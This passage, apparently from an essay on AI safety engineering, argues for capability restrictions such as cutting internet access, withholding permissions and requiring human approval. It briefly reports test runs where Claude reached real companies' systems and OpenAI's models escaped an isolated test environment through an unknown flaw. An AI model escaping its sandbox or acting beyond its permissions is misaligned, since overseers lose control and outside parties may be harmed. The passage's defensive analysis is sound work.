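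For those cases, worst-case reasoning is often more practical when applied to what a system can do than to what it will do. Nobody could have listed every situation that might lead Claude to real companies' systems, and past behaviour often isn't enough to predict which action an agent will choose. But if the test machines had really had no internet connection, none of the six runs could have reached those companies, whatever the models believed. Developers can likewise withhold permission to move money or delete records, require human approval for irreversible actions, or let the system abstain.

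Such restrictions make a system less useful, but that is a much smaller loss than not deploying it at all, and they only have to cover outcomes that would be unacceptable even once. The developer still has to check that the restrictions work. OpenAI had isolated its test environment, but its models got out through a previously unknown flaw.
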